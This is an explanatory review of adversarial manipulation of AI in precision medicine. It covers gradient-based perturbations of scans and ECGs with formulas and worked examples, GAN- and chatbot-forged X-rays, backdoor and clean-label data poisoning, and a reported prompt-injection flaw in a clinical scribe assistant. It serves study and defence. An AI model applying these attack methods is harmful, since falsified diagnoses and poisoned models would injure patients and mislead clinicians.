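# Adversarial data manipulation in AI-driven precision medicine: corrupted diagnoses and therapies, and the effect on trust

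## How precision medicine uses AI and where its data can be altered

Precision medicine bases prevention, diagnosis and treatment on a patient's genes, tissue, medical images, history and environment. Two women with breast cancer may receive different drugs because their tumours carry different mutations, and two people on the same drug may need different doses because their bodies break it down at different speeds. *Multi-modal AI in precision medicine* (Khan, Danishuddin and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to the completion of the Human Genome Project in 2003 and the faster sequencing methods that followed. Precision medicine produces far more data about each patient than a clinician can read, and AI systems now analyse some of it. They search scans for early tumours, predict from genetic variants how a patient will react to a drug, and combine test results with health records to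 suggest a treatment.

An AI system of this kind relies only on data to diagnose a patient, so someone who changes the data can change the diagnosis without touching the software. Data manipulation is the deliberate alteration of data that an AI system learns from or receives.

### One patient's data

Judith, an invented patient, is 46 and has found a lump in her breast. The hospital takes a mammogram, which is a breast X-ray. The machine sends the image to the hospital's picture archive, which passes a copy to an AI system that marks a suspicious area and gives it a score. A radiologist reviews the image and the score and orders a biopsy. A doctor removes a small core of tissue with a needle, and a pathology laboratory slices it, stains it and scans the glass slide into a digital image. Another AI system outlines the tumour cells and estimates how aggressive they look, and a pathologist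 signs the report.

Judith's mother had ovarian cancer, so a sample of Judith's blood also goes to an outside laboratory for a test of BRCA1, a gene whose protein helps cells repair broken DNA. Some inherited variants disable the gene and sharply raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The laboratory's software lists where Judith's sequence differs from a reference sequence. It then looks up each difference in public databases, where laboratories record which variants they consider harmful.

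Finally, a language model connected to the hospital's records uses the reports and Judith's history to draft a treatment recommendation for her oncologist. A harmful BRCA1 variant can be a reason to include a PARP inhibitor, and it may change the advice about surgery. PARP inhibitors block one DNA repair route, which kills tumour cells that have already lost another. If the laboratory had wrongly reported the variant as harmless, the model would have drafted a different plan, and nothing in that plan would have looked wrong.

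All of these systems were trained before Judith arrived. For the mammogram model, developers collected many past images, each with a label such as "cancer" or "no cancer". A training program adjusted the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers came close to the labels. The developers then tested the model on images it had not seen. In use, the model receives a new image (the input) and returns a score (the output), and its parameters don't change. The supplier or the hospital may later retrain it on newer cases, which could include Judith's mammogram with her biopsy result as the label.

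Input manipulation alters the data given to a finished model so that its output for that case changes. Data poisoning alters training data so that the model learns an error, which can affect every later patient. A single false entry can do both if the model is later retrained on it. For example, a false entry in Judith's record can mislead her own doctors this month and a new version of the model next year.

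A good many people handle this data as part of their ordinary work:

| Point on the path | What someone could alter | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| Mammogram | The image, or the patient details attached to it | Radiology technicians, archive administrators, suppliers of scanners and image-transfer software |
| Biopsy slide | The sample's label, the scanned image, the report | Pathology staff, outside laboratories, scanner suppliers |
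| BRCA1 test | The sequence, the list of variants, the public entry on a variant's meaning | Outside laboratory staff, suppliers of analysis software, contributors to public databases |
| Treatment recommendation | Notes, drug lists, family history, documents the model consults | Doctors, nurses, record staff, suppliers of record and dictation software, Judith herself |
| Training and retraining | Past cases and their labels | Data analysts, research coordinators, partner hospitals, publishers of open datasets |
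| The model | Its parameters, code and updates | The developer and the developer's own suppliers |

Few of the people who handle this data would need to break into a system to alter it. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, treat routine insider access as the main threat because technicians, laboratory staff and analysts legitimately add to the data every day. Fewer people have access at the suppliers, but tampering there can affect more institutions. Many medical products start from a foundation model, a large model that its makers train on broad data and others then adapt to specific tasks. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that tampering with one such model at its source could affect 50 to 200 institutions at once, though this figure is their own judgement about a hypothetical scenario.

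### Manipulation, error and theft

Most wrong outputs in medicine do not involve an attacker. A technician may put one patient's label on another patient's slide, which is an accidental error. A mammogram model may do worse on dense breast tissue because its training set contained little of it, which is bias. A hospital may also buy a new scanner whose images differ slightly from those the model was trained on, and the model's accuracy may then slip over the following months, which engineers call drift.

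NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the property they damage: availability, integrity or privacy. Data manipulation, as discussed here, is mainly an attack on integrity, in which the system keeps running but gives the answers the attacker wants. The 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, a pathology supplier to Britain's National Health Service (NHS), was an attack on availability. It severely disrupted pathology services and cost the NHS around £30 million, according to a computer scientist quoted in Healthcare in Europe. Privacy can fail even without an attacker. In October 2026, the Johns Hopkins hospital system had to notify 3,182 patients because an employee had put their data into an unapproved AI tool, which exposed records but did not falsify any (Diaz, 2026).

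These distinctions are clear in theory but harder to apply in a hospital, because manipulation differs from error in intent, which can't be seen in a scan. Abtahi and colleagues give the example of a radiology model that misses early lung cancers more often in some demographic groups. Doctors would probably attribute this to health disparities they already know about, but the cause could equally be a few hundred images that someone planted in the training data.

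### What an attacker wants, knows and can reach

Security researchers describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and access. Abtahi and colleagues consider goals such as harming a particular group of patients, sabotaging a hospital's AI, damaging a competitor, acting on an ideology and benefiting personally.

NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its parameters, and can calculate which pixels of Judith's mammogram most affect the score. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works and can only submit images and see the results. Gray-box attacks fall in between; for example, the attacker may know the model's design but not its parameters. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical, and says that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test how a system withstands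 the worst possible attacker. When an experiment reports a very high success rate, it is worth checking which type of attack it used.

Keeping a model secret gives it only limited protection. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) pointed out that nearly all the successful medical image models of the time were adapted from the same few public networks. An attacker could therefore develop an alteration on a similar model and then try it on the real one.

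Access means what the attacker can change or query. NIST lists control of the training data, the model, the inputs it receives in use, and its source code, as well as the ability to send it queries. It separately notes whether the attacker can change the labels on training cases. The typical attacker in the analysis by Abtahi and colleagues can add cases during data collection and knows roughly what sort of model the hospital uses, but cannot see the training code or access the deployed system. In Judith's case, a radiology technician might control the image and know nothing about the model. An engineer at the supplier could control the image and also know the model. Judith controls only what she tells her doctors, but that still ends up in the notes that the language model reads.

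### Why anyone would do it

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article in *Science*, is the best-known account of the motives for such attacks. It considers financial motives first. In the United States, doctors and hospitals send insurers codes for each diagnosis and procedure, and insurers decide what to pay, increasingly with software that looks for fraud. Some providers already upcode, billing for a related but more expensive service than the one they performed. The article describes medical fraud as a $250 billion industry.

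Doctors can also choose an input to get the output they want without lying. The website of the Endocrine Society, a medical association, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, since insurers would probably refuse the claim. It suggested using the codes for the component diseases that these patients do have, such as high blood pressure.

In one example from the article, an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if an image classifier labels it malignant. A dishonest clinic might first submit pictures of other patients' moles. Once the insurer starts checking that each picture belongs to the right patient, the clinic might use an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the genuine picture calculated to push the model towards a wrong output. Other motives are harder to condemn, such as that of a doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid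 and words the record so that an automated risk score lets the prescription through. Drug companies might also alter the images or sensor readings taken after treatment, if regulators came to accept an algorithm's measurement as proof that a drug works.

Finlayson discounted murder as a motive, telling Axios, "There's way more effective ways to kill a person" (*A blind spot for medical AI*, 2019). In the same article, Matthew Lungren, a medical imaging specialist at Stanford, made a similar argument against the fraud scenario, saying that there were easier ways to defraud the system too.

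Lungren was surely right about 2019. But the escalation argument is about what happens once insurers close off the easy ways, so its strength depends on how much they automate, and recent events support Finlayson on that point. The 2018 paper called it "seemingly inevitable" that insurers would ask for algorithmic confirmation of some diagnoses. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI was deciding on treatment approvals in a six-state pilot programme under Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. Medicare refused an injection three times to an 83-year-old man with a painful back condition, and he learned only at the third refusal that AI had made the decision. A doctor whose patient is refused in this way has a reason to find out which wording gets approval, but nothing in the report suggests that any doctor has falsified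 data to get it.

The financial motive also changes the likely harm. A clinic that exaggerates a finding to be paid does not intend to hurt the patient, but the exaggerated finding stays in the record, where the next doctor will take it as fact and the next round of retraining will use it as accurate data.

### Has it happened?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no corroborated public case of someone deliberately altering data to make a clinical AI system give a wrong diagnosis or treatment recommendation. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no sophisticated attack of this kind in health care. Abtahi and colleagues label their eight scenarios "not documented incidents". Asked in Karolinska Institutet's *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026) whether such poisoning was happening in health care now, Abtahi said he was not suggesting that.

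The *Incident Report* on the website AI Security Wire, however, describes a "confirmed" attack at an NHS trust in the east of England, in which someone altered an estimated 340 to 400 chest X-rays over about six weeks so that an AI screening system would miss disease. It names neither the trust nor the supplier. No statement from a regulator, the NHS or a news organisation seems to support the story, so it does not count as an incident.

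Lists of "AI incidents" need similar care because they can include laboratory results. The security company PointGuard AI, for example, lists a study in which researchers pushed chatbots into giving unsafe treatment advice, including advice dangerous in pregnancy. According to the entry, no patient injury was confirmed.

The security company HiddenLayer (2026) reports finding a vulnerability in a live product rather than a test model. In the fall of 2025, one of its researchers noticed a doctor using an AI assistant that writes up consultations. The assistant was documenting visits for more than two million patients a week. Within two hours, the company's team had found a way to attack it, partly through prompt injection, which is text planted in a language model's input that the model follows as an instruction. This is the company's own account, and it sells protection against such attacks.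 The account describes no attack on patients.

People have manipulated medical software and records where no AI was involved. In January 2020 the US Department of Justice announced a settlement with Practice Fusion, a supplier of electronic health records, over kickbacks from drug companies. The company had taken nearly $1 million from an opioid maker to build an alert that prompted doctors to prescribe that maker's extended-release opioids, and it agreed to pay $145 million (Covington, *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe*, 2020). Practice Fusion corrupted the advice given to doctors without altering patients' data. The case shows that a firm inside the supply chain can be paid to distort the information doctors see.

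The nearest parallel on the data side is a pending criminal case. In January 2026 a grand jury in Texas indicted a Houston transplant surgeon. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas alleges in *Houston transplant doctor indicted for making false statements in patients' medical records* that he entered false statements that made patients on the liver waiting list ineligible for donor organs, without the knowledge of the patients or the rest of their care team. The charges cover five patients between March 2023 and March 2024 and give no motive, according to The Independent's *Houston doctor indicted on charges he falsified records*. The surgeon is presumed innocent unless convicted. If the allegations are true, someone authorized to edit the records shut patients out of an allocation system for months, and the system processed the false entries like any others.

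The lack of confirmed AI cases is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because until recently there were few places to report one. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors only in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). A hospital would also have to notice a problem before reporting it. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that poisoning would commonly go undetected for six to twelve months, and sometimes for years, but there is no real case to measure.

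## Altered and forged scans, slides and heart traces

Someone with access to a patient's mammogram can falsify it in two ways. An adversarial perturbation changes the AI system's score, but the image looks the same to a radiologist. A forgery changes what the image shows, for example by adding or removing a tumour, and can deceive both the radiologist and the software. Researchers have done both in the laboratory, mostly with models they trained for the purpose rather than products hospitals use.

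### How a tiny change moves a score

A model receives an X-ray as a list of numbers giving each pixel's brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white. During training, a program calculates the gradient, which describes how a slight increase in each parameter would change the model's error. An attacker who knows the parameters can hold them fixed and calculate the gradient for the pixels instead. The result shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to make the model wrong.

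The simplest attack uses that map once. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published it in 2014 as the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label and x′ is the altered image. J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct label, and ∇ₓJ is the slope of the loss for each pixel. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1, so every pixel's value changes by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that increases the loss.

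A very simple model shows why this works. Suppose the model multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and a constant to get a score s, and converts the score into a probability of cancer with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The image has 50,000 pixels, roughly the 224 by 224 format that many image models use, and the weights average 0.01 in absolute value. Judith's image scores +3, a 95% probability of cancer.

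The attacker now changes every pixel by 0.01, which is 1% of the range from black to white, darkening pixels with positive weights and brightening those with negative weights. On average, each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but the 50,000 changes together lower it by 5, to −2, and the probability drops to 12%.

Deep networks are not linear, so the slopes shift as soon as the image changes, and one large step can miss the best direction. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes after each one:

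xᵢ₊₁ = clip(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xᵢ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. After each step, the clip operation pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value or left the range from 0 to 1. The final image therefore stays within ε of the original at every pixel, however many steps the attacker takes.

### Accuracy before and after an attack

*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review by Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), cites model accuracies under attack of about 26% for CT, 24% for mammography and 6% for MRI, but not the accuracies before the attack. The figures match those in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, an experiment by Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021) that does give the baselines. The 2026 review's figures therefore describe models from 2021.

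Joel and colleagues adapted VGG16, a general-purpose image network, to classify lung nodules on CT and breast lesions on mammograms as malignant or harmless, and to recognise brain metastases on MRI. They attacked the models with ten steps of projected gradient descent, with ε, the limit on the change to any pixel, set at 0.004. The journal version, *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022), specifies that pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so the largest change was about one step on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary digital image.

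The attack reduced the MRI model's accuracy from 93.6% to 6.4%. Because the test had two possible answers and these figures add up to 100%, the attack probably reversed every answer, including the few that had been wrong. A single-step attack of the same size left accuracy at 43.0%, so repeating the step made a large difference.

As a control, Joel and colleagues attacked models for handwritten digits and for small colour photographs of everyday objects. The same change barely affected the digit model and lowered the photograph model's accuracy from 86% to 72%. The researchers suggest that medical images are easier to attack because these images are so standardised. But image size may explain part of the difference. The digits and photographs have only about 1,000 pixels each, and in the linear example above, fewer pixels mean a smaller shift.

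Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) tested an attack on a chest X-ray model in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, which they describe as a safety audit for clinics in Nigeria. They trained DenseNet121, the network design behind the chest X-ray model CheXNet, on 600 images to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs, and tested it on 150 more. A one-step attack with ε at 0.021 cut its accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0%. The model did worst on healthy patients, recognising 78% of them before the attack and 42% afterwards, when it labelled most of the others as having pneumonia. It also labelled 13 of the 50 COVID-19 patients as having another kind of pneumonia.

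Electrocardiograms record the heart's electrical activity as a line over time. An ordinary perturbation leaves square-edged steps in the line that no heart produces. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* (Wiedeman and Wang, 2024) describes how Han and colleagues had earlier smoothed the perturbation so that it looked natural, and fooled a single network 74% of the time. Wiedeman and Wang then attacked an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs the system averages. The ensemble was wrong about a third of the time at the lowest attack strength, much less often than the single network had been, but it was almost always wrong at five times that strength.

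| Study | Data | Model | Largest change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joel and colleagues | CT, 2,600 lung nodules | VGG16 | 0.4% of pixel range | 75.4% | 25.6% |
| Joel and colleagues | Mammograms, 1,696 breast lesions | VGG16 | 0.4% of pixel range | 76.4% | 23.9% |
| Joel and colleagues | MRI, 4,000 brain lesions | VGG16 | 0.4% of pixel range | 93.6% | 6.4% |
| Gabriel and Yusuf | Chest X-rays, 150 test images | DenseNet121 | 2.1% of pixel range | 89.3% | 62.0% |
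| Wiedeman and Wang | One-channel ECGs, four classes | Ensemble | Strength 10, then 50 | 83.8% | 67–69%, then about 3% |
| Wiedeman and Wang | Twelve-channel ECGs, nine classes | Ensemble | Strength 0.05, then 0.15 | 80.3% | 8–13%, then 0% |

*The two ECG datasets use different scales, so their attack strengths are not comparable. The ranges cover ordinary and smoothed attacks.*

Pathology slides are a different kind of target because of their size. A scanned slide often exceeds a billion pixels, so most systems cut it into patches and combine the results into one answer, as Borra and colleagues explain. An attacker has to alter enough patches to change that answer. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022), Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that convolutional networks, the usual design at the time, were highly vulnerable on slides too, even to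 black-box attacks. Vision transformers, a newer design that relates every part of an image to every other part, were equally accurate on clean slides and far harder to fool. The pattern seems to hold more widely. Gabriel and Yusuf cite later comparisons in which some newer designs resisted attacks better, although no design was safe after ordinary training. Replacing old models may therefore, by itself, make hospitals somewhat harder to attack.

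All the results in the table come from white-box attacks, and Gabriel and Yusuf acknowledge that this may overstate the real risk. But attackers without the model's parameters can still develop an attack on a similar model, and they can use one pattern for many patients. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, added a single pattern with a magnitude of 4% to skin photographs and another to chest X-rays. Each pattern fooled the model on more than 80% of the images. The models had correctly classified 88% of the clean skin images and 98% of the clean X-rays. Malicious software in a hospital's image-transfer system could add such a pattern to every scan without any calculation for individual patients. Attackers can also target language models that read images by writing instructions into the picture, a cruder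 method that is a form of prompt injection.

### Calculated changes and ordinary image faults

Gabriel and Yusuf draw a much broader conclusion from their result, arguing that clinical systems "may already be operating in their adversarial danger zone" because scanner calibration, JPEG compression and faulty transmission alter images by similar amounts. If they were right, hospitals would face this danger even without an attacker.

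Random noise may well be similar in size to a calculated change, but the direction of the change matters far more. In the linear example, if all the weights have the same absolute value and each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random, one pixel still shifts the score by 0.0001. About half the pixels raise the score and half lower it, so the shifts nearly cancel. The typical remainder is 0.0001 multiplied by the square root of 50,000, or about 0.022. The calculated change moved the score by 5, more than 200 times as much. After random noise, the model would still report a 95% probability of cancer.

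Gabriel and Yusuf's experiment shows what an attacker could do to this model, but not how ordinary artefacts affect it. To support their claim, they would have had to test the same model on the same X-rays with either random noise of the same size or real compression faults, and they report neither test.

Compression or a change of scanner can still cause errors because, unlike random noise, it alters neighbouring pixels together. If the model relies on the altered texture, the small shifts can add up. Borra and colleagues describe a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres, in which models trained on images from one manufacturer or protocol lost 0.05 in AUROC on average when tested on images from another. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance. Joel and colleagues also found that the images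 whose classification was easiest to change were more often misclassified without an attack. When they left out the most easily changed 20%, accuracy on the remaining unattacked images rose by about four to six percentage points. Hospitals therefore have good reason to test a model on their own scanners, but they should expect far smaller losses than the collapse under a calculated attack.

Gabriel and Yusuf tried slightly blurring the images as a defence, since blurring averages out fine noise. Accuracy on the attacked images fell further, to 34.7%, which is about what guessing among three diagnoses would achieve. They conclude that the blur destroyed the fine texture the model needed and left the attack in place. The loss of texture is plausible, but whether the attack survived is harder to judge because they give no accuracy for blurred images without an attack. A model trained only on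 sharp images might do just as badly on any blurred image, attacked or not.

Taking a majority vote over five flipped or shifted copies of each image worked better and brought accuracy back to 72.7%. Gabriel and Yusuf also list brief training on attacked images among the failed defences but give no figure for it. Longer training on attacked images helped considerably in experiments by Joel and colleagues but did not restore the original accuracy.

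### Forged findings

An invisible perturbation leaves a tumour in plain view, so if the software calls Judith's mammogram normal, her radiologist has a good chance of noticing the contradiction. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) give this as their reason for studying forgery in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. A forger removes the contradiction by changing the tissue shown in the image.

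In the best-known early demonstration, in 2019, Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel tampered with CT scans of the lungs. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network is trained to produce fakes and a second to distinguish them from real images, so that the first gradually improves. Their system added nodules to some scans and removed them from others. Three radiologists who did not know about the tampering accepted nearly all of the altered scans as genuine, and misjudged most of them even after being warned. The team also hid a small device in a hospital's network, with the hospital's permission, and used it to intercept scans.

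Zhou and colleagues did the same with mammograms two years later and measured the effect on software and people separately. They trained a diagnostic model on images from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, with an AUROC of 0.82. They then used a GAN to remove signs of cancer from positive images and insert them into negative ones. The model reversed its answer on 69.1% of the forged versions of images it had originally classified correctly. Removing signs of cancer changed the answer much more often (42 of 44 images) than adding them (209 of 319).

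If a forger has really erased a tumour from an image, a model that reports no tumour has read the image correctly, and a radiologist would read it the same way. It is therefore a little misleading to say that these images "fooled" the model, and making a model more resistant to perturbations would not help much against a good forgery. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, similarly distinguishes a model misreading a genuine image from an image that is itself false evidence.

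The five breast radiologists in Zhou's study had from under one year to 14 years of experience. They only had to say whether each image was real, and they identified between 29% and 71% of the forgeries. They then viewed 100 pairs of real and forged images side by side, with a third image that highlighted the differences. Afterwards, two radiologists were clearly better at spotting forgeries and two were about the same. The least experienced one got worse, identifying 27% of forgeries, down from 44%. One of the two who improved also became more suspicious of real images and recognised only 49% of them, down from 65%.

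These forgeries had limits that matter less now. The GAN worked at reduced resolution and required training on thousands of mammograms. Today anyone can ask a commercial chatbot to generate an X-ray.

### Synthetic X-rays and the radiologists who read them

Mickael Tordjman and colleagues tested radiologists on real and AI-generated X-rays in a study published in the journal *Radiology* in March 2026. The journal's owner, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), summarises the study in *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026). Seventeen radiologists from 12 centres in six countries, with up to 40 years of experience, looked at 264 X-rays, half of them real. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then available in ChatGPT, had produced 77 of the fakes, which showed various parts of the body. The other 55 were chest X-rays from RoentGen, an open-source image generator from Stanford.

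At first the radiologists did not know the study's purpose. They rated the technical quality of 154 X-rays, 77 real and 77 generated by GPT-4o, and gave a diagnosis for each. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 (41%) said that the set included AI-generated images, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. The 41% is the share of radiologists who suspected any fakes, not the share of fakes they detected.

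The researchers then revealed the purpose of the study and asked the radiologists to sort the images into real and synthetic. On the GPT-4o set, the radiologists were right about 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The best radiologist reached 92% and the worst 58%. On the RoentGen set the average was 70%, and the difference between the two sets could be due to chance. Experience did not help, although specialists in bones and joints did better than the other radiologists.

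Tordjman said the fakes tended to look too perfect. Hall (2026), in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, reports that the radiologists noted overly smooth bones in 47% of cases, uniform grain in 35% and slightly unnatural soft tissue in 30%. Even the most common sign was noted in fewer than half of cases, so none of them is a reliable test, and the makers of image generators will probably remove them anyway.

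Four language models did the same sorting task. On the set that contained GPT-4o's own fakes, GPT-4o classified 85% of the images correctly, GPT-5 (also from OpenAI) 83%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 59% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. On the RoentGen set, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to about 76%. A model that recognises one generator's fakes may therefore miss another's, and a hospital would not know which generator a forger had used. All four models are now well behind the best available, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar fakes matters more than the exact percentages.

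The radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and fake X-rays, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, a short report in the urgent-care journal JUCM. So when a synthetic X-ray showed a fracture, radiologists usually diagnosed it and would presumably have treated a patient for it.

The study doesn't reproduce an attack on a hospital. GPT-4o generated entire X-rays of people who don't exist, but someone targeting Judith would need an image that matched her earlier scans. Radiologists at work can also check a patient's history. Zhou and colleagues expected this check to expose an entirely invented image, but not necessarily one that kept the patient's own anatomy and changed only the finding.

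Wang, Wang and colleagues came closer to that situation in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (July 2026). They used two newer image generators, gpt-image-2 from OpenAI and gemini-3-pro-image-preview from Google, to create chest X-rays with an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lung or pneumonia. Some fakes came from a written description alone. For others, the generator also received a real, normal X-ray from a person of the same sex and similar age, and had to add the disease to it.

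Four radiologists judged these fakes and 320 real X-rays of diseased patients one at a time. They caught 45.0% of the fakes overall. They caught 56.1% of those made from text but only 34.0% of those built on a real X-ray, and 30.2% when the OpenAI model built them this way. They often disagreed about which images were fake, which suggests that the fakes had no obvious sign of forgery. The radiologists recognised some of the fakes they had missed when shown each one beside the corresponding real X-ray, but a hospital that receives a forged scan usually has no genuine copy for comparison.

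They also rejected 7.6% of the real X-rays. Because forgeries must be rare, even this error rate would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an archive of 10,000 scans contains a single forgery of the kind built on a real image. Radiologists with the same error rates would raise about 760 false alarms and have roughly a one-in-three chance of flagging the forgery. No hospital could investigate that many scans to catch, at best, one forgery. Closer inspection will not solve this problem, and Tordjman's team recommends that machines cryptographically sign images as they capture them.

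### Why not simply change the report?

For many insiders, editing a report would be easier than altering a scan, slide or heart trace. Someone with access to a hospital's systems could open the radiologist's report and replace "malignant" with "benign" in a few seconds. The charges against the Houston transplant surgeon, for instance, concern false statements in records, which take no technical skill to make. Perturbations in particular make little sense where a careful radiologist reads every image, since the tumour remains visible.

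People who can alter a scan often can't alter the report. A scanner supplier or an archive administrator handles the image before any report exists, and Mirsky's team intercepted scans at that stage. If the forgery succeeds, the radiologist writes and signs a false report in good faith, so the record contains no suspicious edit for an investigator to find.

A false report is also easier to expose than a forged image. Judith's surgeon, or any doctor she asks for a second opinion, can open the mammogram and see that it does not match the text. If the mammogram itself is forged, every new reading will tend to confirm the mistake. The harm depends on what other evidence there is. Judith has a lump she can feel, so her doctors would probably continue to investigate after a clear mammogram. A woman with no symptoms who attends routine screening would go home without further tests. If someone had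 added a tumour to her image instead, she would go through some distress and an unnecessary biopsy, which would probably reveal the error.

The objection is weakest in cases of fraud. A clinic controls its own report, so an insurer that wants proof will ask for the image, as in the mole example. If only software examines the image, a perturbation may be enough for the fraud to succeed. Tordjman also mentions false evidence in lawsuits and patients with Munchausen syndrome, who fake illness to get medical attention. Such patients would not need access to a hospital system, because a chatbot can now produce a convincing X-ray of a broken bone.

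## Poisoned training data in diagnostic models

An error planted in a diagnostic model through data poisoning can last for as long as hospitals use the model, whereas someone who forges mammograms must forge a new one for each patient. Models that read genomes or medical text are open to the same attack, but it is easiest to explain with images.

### How a false example changes a model

A deep network turns an image into features, such as how ragged the edge of a lump is. Its last step works like the linear model in the previous section, with features in place of pixels. During training, the program compares the model's answer with the label and corrects every weight:

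w ← w − η · (p − y) · h

Here h is the strength of a feature in this image (0 if absent), w is the feature's weight, and p is the model's probability of cancer. The label y is 1 for cancer and 0 for no cancer, and η is a small step size.

One false label has a large effect on a model that is confident of the right answer. Suppose a mammogram shows a cancer and the model gives it a probability of 95%. If the label is correct, p − y (the predicted probability minus the label) is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, and the weights of the features in the image rise slightly. If someone has changed the label to "no cancer", p − y is 0.95, and the same weights fall by 19 times as much. But every correctly labelled cancer pushes the weights back up, so a few wrong labels scattered over a large dataset do little damage.

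This correction does not remove a backdoor, which is a learned error that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, the trigger. Suppose an attacker takes 250 mammograms that show cancer, adds the same small mark to the corner of each and labels them all "no cancer". The false labels lower the weights of both the mark and the tumour features. Thousands of genuine cancers raise the tumour weights again, but no genuine image contains the mark, so h is 0 for that feature and those images never change its weight.

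With a step size of 0.01, the first poisoned image lowers the mark's weight by 0.0095. Later steps are smaller because the model's prediction moves closer to the false label. In five passes through the data, the program processes poisoned images 1,250 times. If each of them would score +3 without the mark and the other weights hold steady, the mark's weight ends up near −5. A scan like Judith's still scores +3 without the mark, a 95% probability of cancer, but with the mark it scores −2, or 12%. In this simple model, the result is the same whether the dataset contains ten thousand clean images or a million.

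In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted backdoors in networks that read handwritten digits and traffic signs. In a traffic-sign network, they found groups of neurons that activated only when the trigger was present, much like the separate weight in this example.

### Wrong labels and correct ones

Anyone who opens one of those 250 mammograms can see a tumour in an image labelled "no cancer". *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) distinguishes this kind of poisoning from clean-label poisoning, in which the altered image keeps its correct label and is much harder to notice.

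A model can learn an error from correctly labelled images. In one method, the attacker starts with images of healthy breasts, labelled "no cancer", and adds a calculated perturbation that makes the usual signs of healthy tissue hard for the model to use. The attacker then adds a mark to the images. Because the usual signs are hard to use, the model learns to associate the mark with "no cancer". When the same mark later appears on a scan with a tumour, the model is more likely to classify the scan as "no cancer".

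A different clean-label method needs no trigger and targets a single image. The attacker alters correctly labelled images until their features inside the network closely resemble those of the target, and the trained model then tends to give the target their label. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum et al., 2020) tested one such attack on photographs. The attack success rate, the share of attacked cases in which the model gives the attacker's intended output, was 92%. Flipping the target photograph from left to right reduced it to 7%. An attacker can't know in advance exactly what Judith's next mammogram will look like, so this would be a poor way to harm her. It might work better on an archived scan that a new model will reread.

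Some of these "clean" images were also visibly damaged. One method changed a photograph of a cat beyond recognition. When Schwarzschild and colleagues limited the change to about 3% of the brightness range, the success rate of the clean-label backdoor dropped from 86% to 10%. Claims that nobody could spot the poisoned images therefore need checking against the images.

### Why an ordinary test finds nothing

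The attacker wants a high error rate on chosen cases and normal accuracy on all others. If C is the set of chosen cases and f is the trained model, the aim is:

Pr[f(x) ≠ y | x in C] ≥ b, and Pr[f(x) = y | x not in C] ≥ a

Here b is the error rate the attacker wants, and a is the accuracy a hospital requires before accepting the model. For a backdoor, C contains every image with the trigger.

A test set measures average accuracy. If the chosen cases make up a share q of the test set, and the model just meets both conditions, the result is:

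accuracy = (1 − q) · a + q · (1 − b)

Only the attacker puts the trigger on images, so an ordinary test set has none with it, and the test measures the model's performance only on clean images. The model could fail on every image with the trigger and still pass. A larger test set of the same kind would not reveal this.

In a study by Gu and colleagues, a traffic-sign network without a backdoor was 90.0% accurate on clean images, and three networks with different backdoors were 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% accurate. When the trigger was present, the three backdoored networks classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign, and a backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The drop of almost three percentage points in one network's accuracy on clean images might have aroused suspicion,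 but a buyer seldom has a copy of the same model without a backdoor for comparison.

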